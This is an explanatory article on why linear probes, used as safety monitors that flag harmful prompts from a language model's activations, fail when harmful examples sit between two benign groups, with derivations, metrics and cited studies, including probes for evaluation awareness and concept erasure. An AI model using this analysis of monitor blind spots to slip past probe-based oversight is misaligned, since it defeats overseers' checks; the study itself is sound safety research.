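# Why linear probes fail when harmful examples lie between two groups of benign ones

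## Probes, directions, and a class that lies between two groups of another

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the numbers inside a neural network. In the language model behind a chatbot, for example, the concept might be whether a user's request is harmful. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and flags the input if the total passes a cut-off. Safety researchers like probes partly because they need little data and computation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, puts the requirement at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input.

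A weighted sum places every input on a single line, from low to high. This works well if harmful requests are at one end, but badly if they are in the middle, between two groups of harmless requests, because any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful group also catches the harmless group above it. The best-known example of this problem is XOR ("exclusive or"), the rule that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

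### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The network's list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. We can think of an activation as a point in space. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where the same geometry applies.

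A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream by taking weighted sums of its coordinates, does its own computation, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

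The model's layers begin with weighted sums, so a weighted sum is also a reasonable first tool for studying them from outside. But a single sum can miss patterns that a layer can use, because the layer takes many sums at once and then applies nonlinear steps to them.

### Fitting a direction

Any function that turns an activation into a score for a concept is a readout. A linear probe is the readout

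w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights fitted to labelled examples, and b is an offset. Take an activation with only two coordinates, (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and an offset of 0.5. The score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The weights define a direction, an arrow in the activation space, and the score depends only on how far x lies along that arrow. Move x at right angles to the arrow and the score does not change at all.

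The method gets its name from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers of image-recognition networks. The paper compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Fitting a probe changes only the probe's weights, so it measures the network without altering it.

The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. It passes the score z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The score of 1.5 above becomes 0.82. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe assigned to an example's correct label, so confident mistakes increase it the most. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, the default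 cut-off for a flag.

A simpler method needs only averages. Let μ_H be the mean activation of the harmful examples and μ_B the mean of the benign ones. The difference-of-means direction is

w = (μ_H − μ_B) / ‖μ_H − μ_B‖

where the division scales the arrow to length one. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted this direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chose the layer where it did best on another 50 of each, and scored new prompts by their position along it. If both classes form round clouds of equal width, the result coincides with the classical Fisher linear discriminant. The condition matters here. A class split into two distant groups is not a round cloud, and its average may fall in the empty space between them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions,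 treats both methods as standard, together with a variant of the second that corrects for the spread of the activations.

The harm direction found in a model depends on how the researcher reduces the activations of a prompt's many tokens to one vector. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens. Llorente-Saguer mostly takes the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt, and uses the last token alone for comparison. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer's two methods gave directions about 73° apart at the same layer, where 90° would mean no overlap, though each direction still separated the prompts well on the other method's activations. An arrangement of classes found at one token position may therefore be absent at another.

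*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) gives two possible explanations for a probe's failure. Either the network contains no information about the concept, or it contains the concept in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The second explanation applies when one class lies between two groups of another. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the photograph's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph is useful to someone standing near the lion.

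A successful probe also needs careful interpretation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "horse", in an image network. For each concept, they then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and fitted a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. Although trained without any examples of their concept, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for chance. Most of the accuracy was therefore available from things that tend to accompany the concept.

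### Prompt sets and measures of success

Work on harmful requests draws on a small stock of public prompt sets:

- AdvBench holds 520 direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench supplies a further 200 harmful requests in its standard part.
- Alpaca holds ordinary instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy.
- XSTest holds 250 hard-benign prompts, which are harmless requests whose wording or topic resembles a harmful one.

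Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the last set, *XSTest*, by hand to catch models that refuse too much. One prompt asks where to buy a can of coke; others ask about killing weeds or stealing a car in a video game. They added 200 unsafe contrasts, most of them minimal edits of a safe prompt. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) is paired with "kill a person". This matching is necessary because the other sets differ in superficial ways. AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions typically do not, and Llorente-Saguer had to remove the punctuation because it was nearly enough on its own to predict the label.

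Three metrics appear throughout the results. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so calculating it doesn't require a cut-off score. Suppose two harmful prompts score 5 and 2, and two benign prompts score 3 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

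Balanced accuracy does depend on a cut-off. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, defines it as the average of recall on each class, where recall is the share of that class the classifier gets right. If a probe never flags anything in a set of 10 harmful prompts and 90 benign ones, its plain accuracy is 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. Balanced accuracy is the better measure here because the probe detects no harmful prompts. The right baseline can be higher than 50%, however. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a classifier given only descriptive facts about each test item, and no activations, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best probe reached 0.97, a gain of 17 points over that baseline.

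TPR at 1% FPR, the strictest of the three, is the share of harmful prompts caught when the cut-off is set so that 1% of benign prompts raise false alarms. With 1,000 benign prompts, this means raising the cut-off until only 10 of them score above it. If 140 of 200 harmful prompts also score above it, the TPR is 70%. The 1% limit is not too strict, since a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would still raise 10,000 false alarms.

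Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in the share of harmful prompts they catch at a low false-alarm rate. Over 12 small models, Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.975, and a direction tuned directly for ranking had 0.982. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first caught 71% of harmful prompts and the second 80%. A dedicated safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

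### A class with the other on both sides

A mode is a region where a class's examples cluster, and one class may have several modes. A class is flanked if its examples lie between two modes of the other class along some axis.

The simplest numerical example has three groups on a line. Half of the benign examples centre on −3 and half on +3, while the harmful examples centre on 0. Each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups hardly overlap. A threshold at 1.5, halfway between the harmful centre and the upper benign one, leaves about 93% of each of those two groups on its own side. But both classes have a mean of 0 on this axis, so their difference of means is also 0, and ranking examples by their position on the axis separates the classes no better than chance.

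Harmful examples that lie between two benign groups along one axis may still differ from both groups along another. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe can use the second axis and ignore the first. Flanking makes a linear probe fail only when no other direction separates the harmful examples from the benign ones. A clean split of the training examples doesn't prove that such a direction exists. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had far more dimensions than examples, and could split the training examples perfectly for all 148 of their concepts, including those on which the probes later made many errors.

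Harmful prompts could lie between two groups of benign ones on a hypothetical axis that measures how alarming a prompt's words are. Requests for recipes and health tips would score low. Requests full of violent words would score high, but many of them are harmless, such as a programmer's question about killing a process or a novelist's request for help with a murder scene. A plainly phrased harmful request, such as a polite question about getting into a neighbour's email account, would score somewhere in between.

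Measurements do not show this ordering. Tsatsos fitted probes on XSTest in four models and tested them on Alpaca and on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes both benign prompts that sound harmful and toxic prompts. At the default cut-off, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of the ordinary Alpaca instructions, 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and 59% to 81% of the toxic ones. This puts the benign prompts that sound harmful in the middle and the toxic ones at the top. The probes were fitted to detect harm rather than alarming words, so these figures don't show how prompts would line up on an axis of wording alone.

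### XOR along its diagonal

The geometry of XOR is enough to produce a flanked class, meaning one that lies between two groups of another. Each corner of a square can represent a combination of two features. Neither feature is present at the bottom left, only the first at the bottom right, only the second at the top left, and both at the top right. The XOR label is true when exactly one feature is present, so the true class has two modes, at the bottom right and top left corners, and the false class has two modes at the other corners.

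Projecting the square's corners at right angles onto the diagonal from bottom left to top right puts the two false corners at the ends and both true corners at the midpoint, so the order along the line is false, true, false. If the sides of the square are 3√2 long (about 4.24) and every example carries noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the result is exactly the three-group case above, with groups centered at −3, 0 and +3.

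XOR is harder than three groups in a row because it has two diagonals, and each class lies between two groups of the other along one of them. Three groups in a row need only one feature and have no second diagonal.

The four points need not form an exact square either. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, take two perpendicular vectors a and b and put one class at a + b and −(a + b), and the other at a − b and −(a − b). If a and b differ in length, the square becomes a rectangle. The two middle points then move apart along the diagonal but stay between its ends.

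Only some labels built from two conditions cause this problem. Two classes are linearly separable if one flat boundary divides them. The textbook section *Squashed Linear Functions*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, draws such boundaries for AND (both conditions hold) and OR (at least one holds), but none exists for XOR (exactly one holds). If we count the conditions that hold, AND is true only at 2, so a cut-off at 1.5 isolates it, and OR is true at 1 or 2, so a cut-off at 0.5 works. XOR is true at 1 but false at 0 and 2, so no single cut-off isolates it. The XSTest pair about killing is an example of AND, because the request is harmful only if the verb is violent and the target is a person. Harmful requests therefore have a count of 2, and a cut-off at 1.5 separates them from benign ones.

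In XOR, one condition has to reverse the effect of the other. Four invented requests show how this could happen. The first condition is that the verb means stopping something, and the second is that the object is dangerous.

| Request | Verb means stopping | Object is dangerous | Conditions that hold | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a smoke alarm | no | no | 0 | no |
| Start a fire in a house | no | yes | 1 | yes |
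| Disable a smoke alarm | yes | no | 1 | yes |
| Put out a fire in a house | yes | yes | 2 | no |

A readout that simply added up the two conditions would give its highest score to the person putting out the fire.

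## What a linear score can achieve: the derivations

We can work out the limits of a linear probe from the three groups on a line, with benign examples around −3 and +3 and harmful ones around 0. To make the example more like a real activation, we can add 895 coordinates of pure noise, with the same standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in both classes. The total of 896 coordinates matches the width of the residual stream in some small language models. Only the original line, the flanking axis, carries any information about harm.

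### Difference of means and Fisher's discriminant

The harmful and benign means are equal on the flanking axis and on every noise coordinate, so μ_H − μ_B is the zero vector and there is no difference-of-means direction.

A researcher would never measure a difference of exactly zero between the two averages, because sample averages contain errors. With 100 random examples of each class, the averages typically differ by about 0.14 on each noise coordinate and by about 0.33 on the flanking axis, where the benign examples are more spread out. Over 896 coordinates, these errors add up to an arrow about 4.2 units long from one average to the other. That is longer than the 3 units between the harmful centre and either benign one, even though the true averages are equal, so a long arrow is no evidence of a real difference. This arrow points about 85° away from the flanking axis, and a new sample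 would give one pointing in a completely different direction.

A simple check is therefore to compute the direction twice, on separate halves of the data. In the example, the cosine between the two directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) would almost always be within 0.1 of zero. A real difference in means can give a cosine near 1. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions from the contrast between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that read as ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wording on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995.

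Fisher's linear discriminant corrects the difference of means for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_H − μ_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Any matrix times a zero vector is zero, so the correction cannot help. On a finite sample it makes things slightly worse. The benign variance on the flanking axis is 1 + 3² = 10 and the harmful variance is 1, for an average of 5.5. Fisher's method therefore divides the arrow's component on that axis by about 5.5 and leaves the noise coordinates nearly unchanged, which turns the arrow further from the one axis that matters.

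### Logistic regression

Logistic regression doesn't use the class means explicitly, so it might seem able to escape the problem. Its gradient shows why it can't. Let y be 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one, and let p be the probability of harm that the probe assigns. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights, for one example, is

(p − y)x

Start with all weights and the offset at zero, so that p = ½ everywhere. Each harmful example then contributes −½x and each benign example +½x. If the classes are equally common, the average is

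−¼(μ_H − μ_B)

Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so its first step is along the difference of means. If the means are equal, the gradient is zero and the first step leaves the weights unchanged. The same holds for classes of unequal size if the offset starts at the value that makes p equal to π, the share of harmful examples, except that the factor ¼ becomes π(1 − π).

The logistic loss is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), so a point where its gradient is zero must be a minimum, not a maximum or a saddle point. The best possible probe therefore gives every prompt the same probability.

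Suppose the probe puts a weight of 1 on the flanking axis. Ignoring noise, the lower benign group scores −3 and the upper group scores +3. A benign example with score z has a loss of log(1 + e^z), so the losses are 0.05 and 3.05. Their average is 1.55, compared with 0.69 if the probe gave both groups a score of zero. Confidently misclassifying the upper group raises the loss more than confidently classifying the lower group correctly reduces it, and reversing the sign of the weight only swaps the groups.

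*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the general result that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so replacing every example with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss, as the benign scores of −3 and +3 illustrate. If the class means are equal, this replacement puts all the examples at the same point, where a predictor can only output a constant.

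The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If a constant is optimal, the class means must be equal, because any difference between them would make the gradient nonzero. So logistic regression learns nothing from unlimited data exactly when the class means are equal. Belrose and colleagues show that equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate. Marks and Tegmark (2023) conclude in *The Geometry of Truth* that, for two classes, projecting out a single direction can erase the linearly available information only if that direction is the difference of means.

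LEACE deliberately creates this condition by making the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The edit leaves nonlinear traces of a concept in place, and they note that a network trained under such edits might learn to use those traces.

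The abstract of *LEACE* describes a method that "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", but the proof covers only convex losses. Classification error is not convex, since a mistake counts the same whether the score is slightly or wildly wrong. The proof doesn't cover AUROC either. Suppose that 75% of benign examples are close to −1, 25% are close to +3, and the harmful examples are close to 0. The benign mean is −0.75 + 0.75 = 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from this axis. Yet a harmful example scores above a benign one 75% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.75. A direction tuned directly for ranking, like the one Llorente-Saguer tested, could pick up this difference when logistic regression misses it.

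### Symmetric classes have an AUROC of 0.5

To rule out a useful ranking, we need a stronger condition than equal means. Suppose both classes are symmetric about the same centre c, meaning that replacing each x with 2c − x leaves each class's distribution unchanged.

1. Take any linear score, s = w·x + b, and let m be its value at the centre.
2. The reflection turns a score of s into 2m − s, so within each class the scores are symmetric about m.
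3. Draw one harmful and one benign example at random. Reflecting both reverses their order, so the harmful one is above the benign one exactly as often as it is below.
4. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.5.

The argument holds for every direction w, including the one that runs straight through all three groups and the 895 useless directions, so more data or better fitting can't change the result.

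The four corners of XOR satisfy the condition, because reflecting the square through its centre swaps opposite corners, which have the same label. Meng and colleagues use this symmetry to show that every linear predictor without an offset is right exactly half the time on their XOR data. Their result is about accuracy, and it depends on the boundary passing through the centre. A linear predictor with an offset can move the boundary and be right more than half the time.

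A direction that carries no information about the property being probed can also have a measured AUROC well above 0.5. Noël re-examined scores that another researcher had published for how well four models represent being under evaluation. Each score was the largest distance, above or below, between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël recomputed the directions after randomly swapping the labels in each training pair, which removed any information about evaluation. The scores of these new directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69, and the directions from swapped labels reached 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

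Taking the best of many layers and ignoring the sign probably inflate such scores, because both make random variation look like success. Superficial differences between the test prompts probably inflate them too. A classifier that only counted words could separate the prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, and an arbitrary direction can pick up some of that difference. So 0.5 is the right baseline for one direction at one layer, both fixed in advance, but not for the best of thirty layers.

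### One cut can still beat chance

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still have a useful cut-off, because the AUROC summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful examples flagged (the true positive rate, or TPR) against the share of benign examples flagged (the false positive rate, or FPR) as the cut-off falls from the highest score to the lowest.

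Without noise, the curve for the three groups has one step. As the cut-off moves down past the upper benign group, the curve runs along the bottom of the plot to an FPR of 50%, with no harmful examples caught. The curve then goes straight up to a TPR of 100% as the cut-off passes the harmful group, and runs along the top to the right-hand corner as the cut-off passes the lower benign group. The area under the curve is half the plot, so the AUROC is 0.5.

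At the top of the step, the probe flags all of the harmful examples and half of the benign ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. In XOR, a boundary that cuts off one corner of the square also achieves 0.75, because it correctly classifies all of one class and half of the other.

No linear score can achieve a balanced accuracy above 0.75 when both classes are symmetric about the same centre. A cut-off above the centre flags at most half of each class, and a cut-off below it flags at least half of each. Either way, the TPR and FPR differ by at most 0.5. Balanced accuracy is ½ + (TPR − FPR)/2, so it is at most 0.75.

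Noise lowers this a little. In the running example, consider a probe that flags everything below a cut-off t. The best t is the point where the harmful and benign densities are equal. Near the upper benign group we can ignore the lower one, so the condition is

e^(−t²/2) = ½ e^(−(t−3)²/2)

Taking logarithms gives 3t = 4.5 + log 2, or t ≈ 1.73. This cut-off flags 95.8% of harmful examples and passes 44.9% of benign ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.70. Nearly all the benign examples it passes are from the upper group.

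Logistic regression would not find this cut-off, because with enough data its weights on the flanking axis shrink to zero. A researcher would need to know the axis already and choose the cut-off by counting errors. The cut-off is still useful for diagnosis, because if a fixed direction has an AUROC near 0.5 on new examples but some cut-off along it reliably achieves a balanced accuracy of 0.70, one class probably lies on both sides of the other.

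A balanced accuracy of 0.70 would be of little use in a safety filter. In the running example, a probe that flags high scores needs a cut-off of about 5.05 to keep false alarms to 1%. That cut-off is well inside the upper tail of the upper benign group, and only about 2 in 10 million harmful examples score that high.

### Unequal flanks

It would be a coincidence if the two benign groups were exactly equal in size. Suppose 95% of benign examples are far below the harmful ones and 5% are far above. The benign mean is then well below the harmful mean, so difference of means and logistic regression both recover the axis along which the groups lie. A random harmful example outscores a random benign one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95.

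But the top 5% of benign examples all score higher than every harmful one. A cut-off that flags only 1% of benign examples must therefore be above every harmful example, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

The same reasoning gives the results for any split between widely separated groups:

| Benign examples above the harmful ones | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0% |
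| 25% | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.9975 | 100% |

The last column jumps because a linear score can flag every example in a benign group if that group's share of the benign data is below the allowed false-alarm rate. The figures are similar when the groups overlap slightly. For example, suppose the benign groups are centred at −3 and +3 and the harmful examples at 0, with the usual noise. If the benign examples are split 95/5, the score has an AUROC of 0.93 and catches about 6 in 100,000 harmful examples at a 1% false-alarm rate.

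With the 95/5 split, the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 but catches none of the harmful requests at 1% FPR. If the two classes' scores instead followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with the same AUROC would have a TPR of 50% at that FPR.

A probe can fail on a rare benign group and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and benign examples. A group that makes up 5% of benign examples can lower it by at most 0.05. The group may even be missing from the test set. If 2% of benign requests come from the group, a random test set of 50 benign requests has about a 36% chance of containing none of them, and the probe can then appear perfect.

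The AUROC also depends on who uses the system. Suppose the rare group is questions from security researchers. The same model and probe might have an AUROC of 0.95 on general traffic and 0.5 at a security company where such questions make up half of the benign requests. For this reason, the TPR at a low FPR is a better test for flanking in real models than the AUROC, provided the benign test prompts include enough unusual ones.

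### When another direction separates the classes

A linear probe can still work if the classes also differ in some other direction. Put the harmful examples at (0, 1) and the two benign groups at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The harmful class still lies between the benign groups on the horizontal axis, but a cut-off of 0.5 on the vertical axis separates the classes perfectly. Both standard methods would find the vertical direction, because the difference of means is (0, 1).

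How well this works depends on the size of the vertical gap relative to the noise. With a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a gap of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a gap of 4 gives 0.998. A network can therefore add a coordinate that lets a linear probe detect a flanked class, and later layers sometimes do this.

The university course chapter *Linear Separability* gives the general condition that two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

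If the two hulls share a point, no cut-off on a linear score can separate the classes. A linear score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so the shared point would have to score above the cut-off as an average of harmful examples and below it as an average of benign ones, which is impossible. If the hulls do not meet, the classes are separated by the flat boundary that crosses the line between the hulls' two closest points at its midpoint and at a right angle.

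For benign points at −3 and +3, the convex hull is the segment between them, which contains the harmful point at 0. Moving the harmful point up to (0, 1) puts it outside the segment. In XOR, the convex hull of each class is a diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross at the centre.

If the two classes have equal means, their convex hulls overlap, because the shared mean belongs to both. The hulls can also overlap when the means differ, as they do with the 95/5 split. No linear boundary can then separate the classes perfectly, even though the AUROC is 0.95. Equal means also prevent a linear score from achieving a lower convex loss than a constant score. If both classes are symmetric about the same point, no linear score can rank them usefully.

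### Perfect training accuracy without any learning

Under the hull condition, noise can make a finite set of examples linearly separable in high dimensions. Take one example from each of the three groups, with the harmful one at 0 and the benign ones at −3 and 3, and give each a second coordinate of random noise. The points might become (−3, 0.4), (0, −0.7) and (3, 0.1), which no longer lie on a line. A cut-off at −0.3 on the noise coordinate then isolates the harmful example. This boundary won't generalize, because the next harmful example may well have a noise coordinate of +0.9. With 895 noise coordinates, a linear probe can separate hundreds of examples at once in this way.

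A counting theorem makes this precise. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report that led to his better-known paper of 1965, asked how many of the 2^N ways to divide N points into two classes a flat boundary can produce. The answer for boundaries through the origin in d dimensions is

C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1]

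The points must be in general position, which here means that no d of them are linearly dependent. A probe with an offset has one more adjustable number, so we replace d with d + 1.

The proof adds one point at a time. Take a division of the first N points that some boundary achieves. The new point can always join at least one of the two classes. It can join either if one of the separating boundaries could pass through the new point itself, because a tiny tilt would then put it on whichever side we like. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so there are C(N, d − 1) such divisions. Hence

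C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule gives the formula. We can check it on the corners of a square. With N = 4 and d = 3 (two coordinates and an offset), the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. The two missing divisions are XOR and its reverse.

The fraction of divisions that are separable equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is no greater than d, this probability is 1, so every division is separable. If N = 2d, it is exactly one half. Cover therefore described a linear unit as having a capacity of two examples per adjustable weight, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) uses the same halfway point to define capacity.

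A linear probe on 896 coordinates has 897 parameters, counting the bias. Since 200 is far below 897, the probe can perfectly fit all 2^200 possible labellings of 200 examples, including the true labels, their reverse, and labels assigned by coin flips. Even with 1,794 examples, half of all labellings would still be separable. This explains why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found perfectly separated training splits for every concept.

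The symmetry result determines how a fitted probe performs on new examples. The probe's weights define a direction, and every direction has an AUROC of 0.5 on the running example. If the boundary also passes through the centre, the accuracy is 50%. A probe can therefore classify all its training examples correctly and still perform at chance on new ones, without any error in the code.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training set would put it in different classes. When the training examples don't outnumber the dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For randomly labelled examples in a high-dimensional space, the probability of ambiguity under his formula stays close to 1 until there are about two examples per dimension. At ten per dimension it is still about one in nine.

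The assumption of general position matters because fewer labellings are separable when the points lie in a smaller subspace, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. For example, if the 200 activations occupied only 50 of the 896 dimensions, fewer than one random labelling in a billion would be separable under the coin-toss rule. Real activations usually vary at least slightly in many more than 50 directions, and a probe with no penalty on large weights can use even tiny variations.

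A more basic objection is that real labels aren't random. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, calls theories like Cover's "almost of no use to pattern recognition" because they treat all labellings as equally likely. Cover left out the tendency of real examples to cluster by category, as well as training methods that place the boundary midway between the classes. Both can make a probe accurate on new data long before it has as many training examples as dimensions, which is why probes trained on a few hundred examples can work. But training accuracy is still not useful evidence, because it is 100% both for a concept with well-separated means and for a class that has the other class on both sides of it along the only informative axis. A researcher needs held-out examples to tell these cases apart.

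## How layers create and remove the arrangement

A linear probe can fail at one layer of a network and succeed at the next, because the next layer moves the classes relative to each other. Only the nonlinear steps in that layer can make harmful examples that lie between two benign groups detectable by a linear probe. If the layer only computed y = Mx, where M is a table of weights, a probe on y would compute w·(Mx), which is another weighted sum of x, so it could do no better than a probe on x.

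### Folding the axis

The simplest nonlinear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two of these units are enough to compute an absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The sum is the absolute value of the original number, so benign examples at −3 and +3 both move to 3, and harmful examples at 0 stay at 0. The class means now differ, so difference of means and logistic regression can both separate the classes again.

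With the usual noise, the folded values average 0.80 for harmful examples and 3.00 for benign ones. A score that flags small values has an AUROC of 0.97, up from 0.5 before folding. The best cut-off is still about 1.73, but it now separates both benign groups from the harmful examples instead of only one, which raises the balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.91. The remaining errors come from the overlap between the groups, so no other readout of this axis could do better.

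The fold has to be in the right place to move the harmful group out of the middle. Folding the line at +3 instead of 0 puts the three groups at 6, 3 and 0, with the harmful group still between the other two.

In a transformer, the layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the three groups remain in a row along the original axis, but a new direction now separates the classes. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, with nearly the same effect. One of them, GELU, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the sum above gives 0 at 0 and 2.99 at ±3.

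Two units can also compute XOR. Let a and b be 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

| Conditions that hold | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second unit switches on only when both conditions hold, and its weight of −2 then cancels the first unit's contribution. In the invented requests about fires and smoke alarms, this lowers "put out a fire in a house" from the highest count to the same value as "install a smoke alarm".

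### Dividing by length

A network can separate a flanked class without ReLU units by dividing each vector by its length. If the middle class is at (0, 1) and the two outer groups are at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the second coordinate is 1 for every example and can't distinguish the classes. The middle point has length 1, so division leaves it unchanged. The outer points have length √2, so they become (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate is now 1 for the middle class and 0.71 for the outer groups, so a cut-off at 0.85 separates them.

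Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, use layer normalisation to solve XOR. They rotate the square of XOR points by 45° and flatten it onto a horizontal line above the origin, which puts one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Dividing each point by its distance from the origin then puts the middle class at height 1 and the outer class at 0.58, so a horizontal line can separate them. They also prove that a network three units wide, with only weighted sums and normalisation steps, can reproduce any labelling of m examples if the number of layers grows in proportion to m. The proof constructs suitable weights but doesn't show whether training would find them.

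Layer normalisation in transformers subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then rescales the vector to a fixed length. RMSNorm, a common variant, only rescales. Most current language models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each layer reads it, so a linear probe on the raw stream can miss a distinction that the next layer could detect with a single weighted sum.

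Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found this in small transformers (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025). They trained the models on sequences of two facts, each made of a subject and an attribute, such as a country and its capital. Either both attributes were correct or both were random, so a model could predict the second attribute better if it could tell whether the first was correct.

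A simplified version of their mechanism shows why length matters. The model looks up the subject that belongs to the stated attribute, adds 1 to that subject's coordinate, and subtracts 1 from the coordinate of the given subject. For a true fact, the two cancel. A false fact leaves +1 on one coordinate and −1 on another. Over many false facts, each coordinate is positive as often as negative, so both classes have a mean of zero, but false facts have longer vectors. If we add a coordinate that always equals 1, the vector for a true fact has length 1 and the vector for a false fact has length √3. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the constant coordinate at 1 for true facts and reduces it to 0.58 for false ones.

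Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their full version of this mechanism, a linear boundary can separate true from false at the first attribute only with normalisation. They then trained a one-layer model with 512 subjects and let it learn its own vectors. Linear probes did no better than guessing before the normalisation step and separated the classes after it. Ravfogel and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and think it unlikely that large language models use the same mechanism.

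Normalisation helps only when the informative coordinates make up a large share of the vector's length. A ReLU unit can give irrelevant coordinates zero weight, but the length of a vector depends on all of them. In the running example with 896 coordinates, harmful activations have an average length of 29.9 and benign ones 30.1, and noise varies these lengths by about 0.7. Adding a constant coordinate and dividing by length would therefore give an AUROC of only about 0.56.

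### Learning the fold from examples

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. Meng and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find them in a two-layer ReLU network trained on the XOR data described earlier. With u = a + b and v = a − b, one class sits at u and −u and the other at v and −v. Each input also has a second part that contains only noise, and a small share p of the labels are wrong. Half of the network's hidden units add to the score and half subtract from it, and training changes only the first-layer weights.

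In logistic regression, the examples at u and −u cancel out. A ReLU unit avoids this. If its random starting weights lean towards u, it outputs zero for examples at −u, so only the examples at u affect its weights, and they move it further towards u. A unit that starts out leaning towards −u moves further towards −u in the same way. Together, the two kinds of unit compute |u·x|, the same fold as before. The subtracting units do the same for v.

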